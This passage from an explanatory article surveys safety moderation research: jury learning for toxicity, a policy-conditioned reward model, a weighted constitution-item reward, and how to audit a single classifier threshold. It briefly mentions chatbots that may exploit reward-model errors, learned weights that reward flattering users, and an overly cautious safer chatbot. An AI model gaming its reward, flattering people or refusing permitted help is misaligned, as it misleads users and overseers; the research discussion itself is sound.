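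Suppose women in the dataset would rate a comment 1.4 on average and men 0.7. A jury of six women and six men would give it 1.05, while one of four women and eight men would give it 0.93. The researchers set the threshold at 1, so the first jury would find the comment toxic and the second wouldn't. Jury learning therefore still uses a threshold, but makes explicit whose ratings the threshold applies to.

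The method works much like a film recommendation service, which predicts what someone will like from their earlier ratings and those of similar people. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals.

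The conventional classifier was also much less accurate for some groups. Its error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. For the average rating of a ten-person panel, the conventional classifier had an error of 0.41 and jury learning 0.27.

The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to choose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, people who weren't white held 2.9 times as many seats as the original dataset would imply. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of the conventional classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that divided raters more than usual. Some of these reversals may have come from the more accurate model rather than the choice of jurors. Running the same model with a jury that matched the original dataset would show how many.

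Whoever chooses the jurors can choose them to get a particular result. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, and warn that a company might use juries to avoid responsibility for its moderation decisions. The method also needs personal information about raters, such as their politics or sexual orientation, which could leak. Not collecting this information may protect raters only to a limited extent, since someone could try to infer it from their ratings and survey answers, as *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) did.

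### A reward model that reads the policy

Training builds one idea of safety into most reward models, which is a problem for developers who judge answers by a written policy. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, CSRM, that takes the policy as input along with the conversation. The same violent scene can then score well under a film studio's policy and badly under a language-learning service's policy.

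CSRM was trained to follow the policy using real conversations that stayed the same while the rules changed. Adding a rule that an answer breaks changes the answer's label from safe to unsafe. CSRM was also trained on stricter and more lenient wordings of the same rule, so that its score would reflect how serious a violation was.

The table gives F1 in per cent on three test sets. CoSApien and DynaBench cover policies that were not in CSRM's training data, which did include BeaverTails.

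| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 94.6 | 75.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from which CSRM was trained | 81.4 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.0 | 13.1 | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 85.9 | 66.4 | 87.3 |

Llama Guard's 13.1% shows how badly a guard trained on one policy can do under others. CSRM was clearly best on CoSApien, and its probabilities there were closer to the actual share of unsafe answers than those of any rival. But CoSApien has only 200 answers, and on DynaBench CSRM was barely better than the general model it started from.

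CSRM doesn't always follow the policy, though. Jiang and colleagues tested it on answers that each broke a single rule, and it classified 84% of them as unsafe. When they deleted the relevant rule, it still classified about 72% as unsafe. The figure fell to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. A developer who relaxes a policy by deleting a rule may see little change in CSRM's classifications.

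Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM to train chatbots. With their main reinforcement learning method, CSRM gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on all five policies they tried, but using the general Llama model as the reward always produced a safer chatbot. For an Arab publisher's policy, the chatbot trained with CSRM scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, while the one trained with Llama scored 0.92 and 3.80. They consider the safer chatbot too cautious, but a developer who puts safety first might prefer it. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether chatbots learn to exploit CSRM's mistakes.

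Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as safe here. Changing the policy doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it requires new human labels, because a threshold that worked under the old rules may not work under the new ones.

### A reward made of separate rules

Another way to make a reward easier to change is to split it into parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its chatbot Claude should behave. They used a language model to turn it into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or helping someone cause harm, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is the weighted sum

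$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. They estimated the initial weights from rankings by language models, then changed some by hand.

The four replies about bleach and ammonia illustrate the effect. In this invented example, enabling harm has a weight of −5 and helping the user has a weight of 2.

| Reply | Enables harm | Helps | Rude | Reward if rudeness has weight −1 | Reward if rudeness has weight −3 |
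|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning with swearing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Polite but dangerous advice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite correct warning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the larger penalty for rudeness, a threshold of 0 blocks the correct warning that contains swearing. An ordinary reward model would give only a low score, but here the developer can see that the rudeness penalty caused it and change that penalty's weight.

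A weighted sum also allows helpfulness to make up for harm. A thorough methamphetamine recipe that scores 1 for harm and 1 for helpfulness gets −3 with these weights, but 1 if the weight for helpfulness rises to 6. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight for helpfulness, their chatbots became both more helpful and more harmful. A developer could avoid this trade-off by setting a separate threshold for the harm item, so that helpfulness can't make up for failing it.

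Separate weights can also reveal mistakes in the training data. For one of the three language models used, the estimated weights rewarded flattering the user, although the constitution discourages it. Penalising flattery made the trained chatbots' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. In another experiment, researchers added gender bias to the preference labels. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the separate items changed little.

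Language models scored the items and graded most of the results, so these experiments don't show how well the rewards match people's judgements. Gaebler and colleagues also note that the weights can't control behaviour missing from the list, and that a model trained harder might exploit errors in the scoring. The method also doesn't determine which values are right, since someone still has to write the items and set the weights.

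Scoring 10,000 answers on 89 items requires 890,000 scores. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, reduced this kind of work by choosing five rules out of 100 for each pair of answers. They favoured rules that were relevant to the request and on which the two answers differed most. A reward model trained on the resulting preferences led RewardBench's safety ranking in January 2025. But the model learned only from comparisons, so its score has no fixed zero point. Readers also can't tell from the score which rules mattered.

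### When to keep one threshold

A single threshold is often the only practical choice for large volumes of text. If a service produces 10 million answers a day and sends 5% of them to reviewers, they must review 500,000 answers a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Human review is even less practical for filtering billions of web pages for training data.

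Users in a live conversation won't wait two minutes for a human reviewer, and a guard that reasons at length or scores dozens of rules also delays each answer. Developers can still use these slower methods afterwards on a sample of conversations to check what the threshold let through.

A fixed threshold also gives identical texts the same verdict as long as the scorer doesn't change, though this means it repeats its mistakes. Two reviewers who are each wrong 15% of the time, independently, would disagree on about a quarter of answers. If a website removes someone's comment but leaves an identical one up, that person can reasonably complain.

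### How to check a single threshold

Developers who keep one threshold can test it as follows:

1. Write down the policy and fix the threshold before looking at the test labels.
2. Divide the scores into bands and draw a random sample of texts from each one.
3. Have at least five people rate each text without seeing its score, and keep all the ratings.
4. Weight the results by how many texts each band contains.
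5. Report the miss rate and the false-positive rate, with intervals, for all texts and for each relevant group.
6. Repeat the test whenever the language model, the scorer or the policy changes.

Sampling from every band matters because a test made up only of flagged texts says nothing about misses. Weighting matters because the sample will contain far more high-scoring texts than ordinary use does. Suppose the developer of the 10,000 answers above labels 400 from the low band, 100 from the middle and all 100 from the top, and finds 2, 15 and 90 unsafe. With $N_b$ answers in band $b$, of which people labelled $n_b$ and found $u_b$ unsafe, the estimated number of unsafe answers is

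$$\sum_b N_b\,\frac{u_b}{n_b} = 47 + 75 + 90 = 212$$

Each labelled answer in the low band represents 23.5 answers, and each one in the middle band represents five. Weighting the answers by these numbers greatly changes the results for a threshold that blocks only the top band.

| | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Recall | 84% | 42% |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 0.1% |

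The estimate of recall depends heavily on the 2 unsafe answers found among the 400 labelled from the low band. The 95% interval for that band's unsafe rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 6 and about 170 unsafe answers in the whole band. Even if the figures for the other bands were exact, recall could be from 27% to 53%. If people labelled 2,000 answers from the low band and found 10 unsafe, the range would narrow to 36% to 48%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into texts that look safe, unless the developer needs to know only the false-positive rate.

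Each text needs several ratings because one person's standard can change the result. Of the two people who judged the 1,050 exchanges, one called 103 (10%) harmful and the other 161 (15%). Developers can report both error rates under a majority vote and under a stricter rule, such as two objections out of five, to show how much the choice of rule changes them.

Developers should break down results by the groups that texts mention, the languages and dialects of the texts, and the people who rate them. If the threshold works much worse for one group, developers can consider a separate threshold for that group or a better classifier.

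How much work it takes to repeat the check depends on what changed. If the scorer was updated, the developer can rescore the same texts and reuse the human ratings. If the chatbot was updated, it writes different answers, so people have to rate a new sample. If only the policy changed, the developer can reuse the old texts, but people need to rate them again under the new rules.
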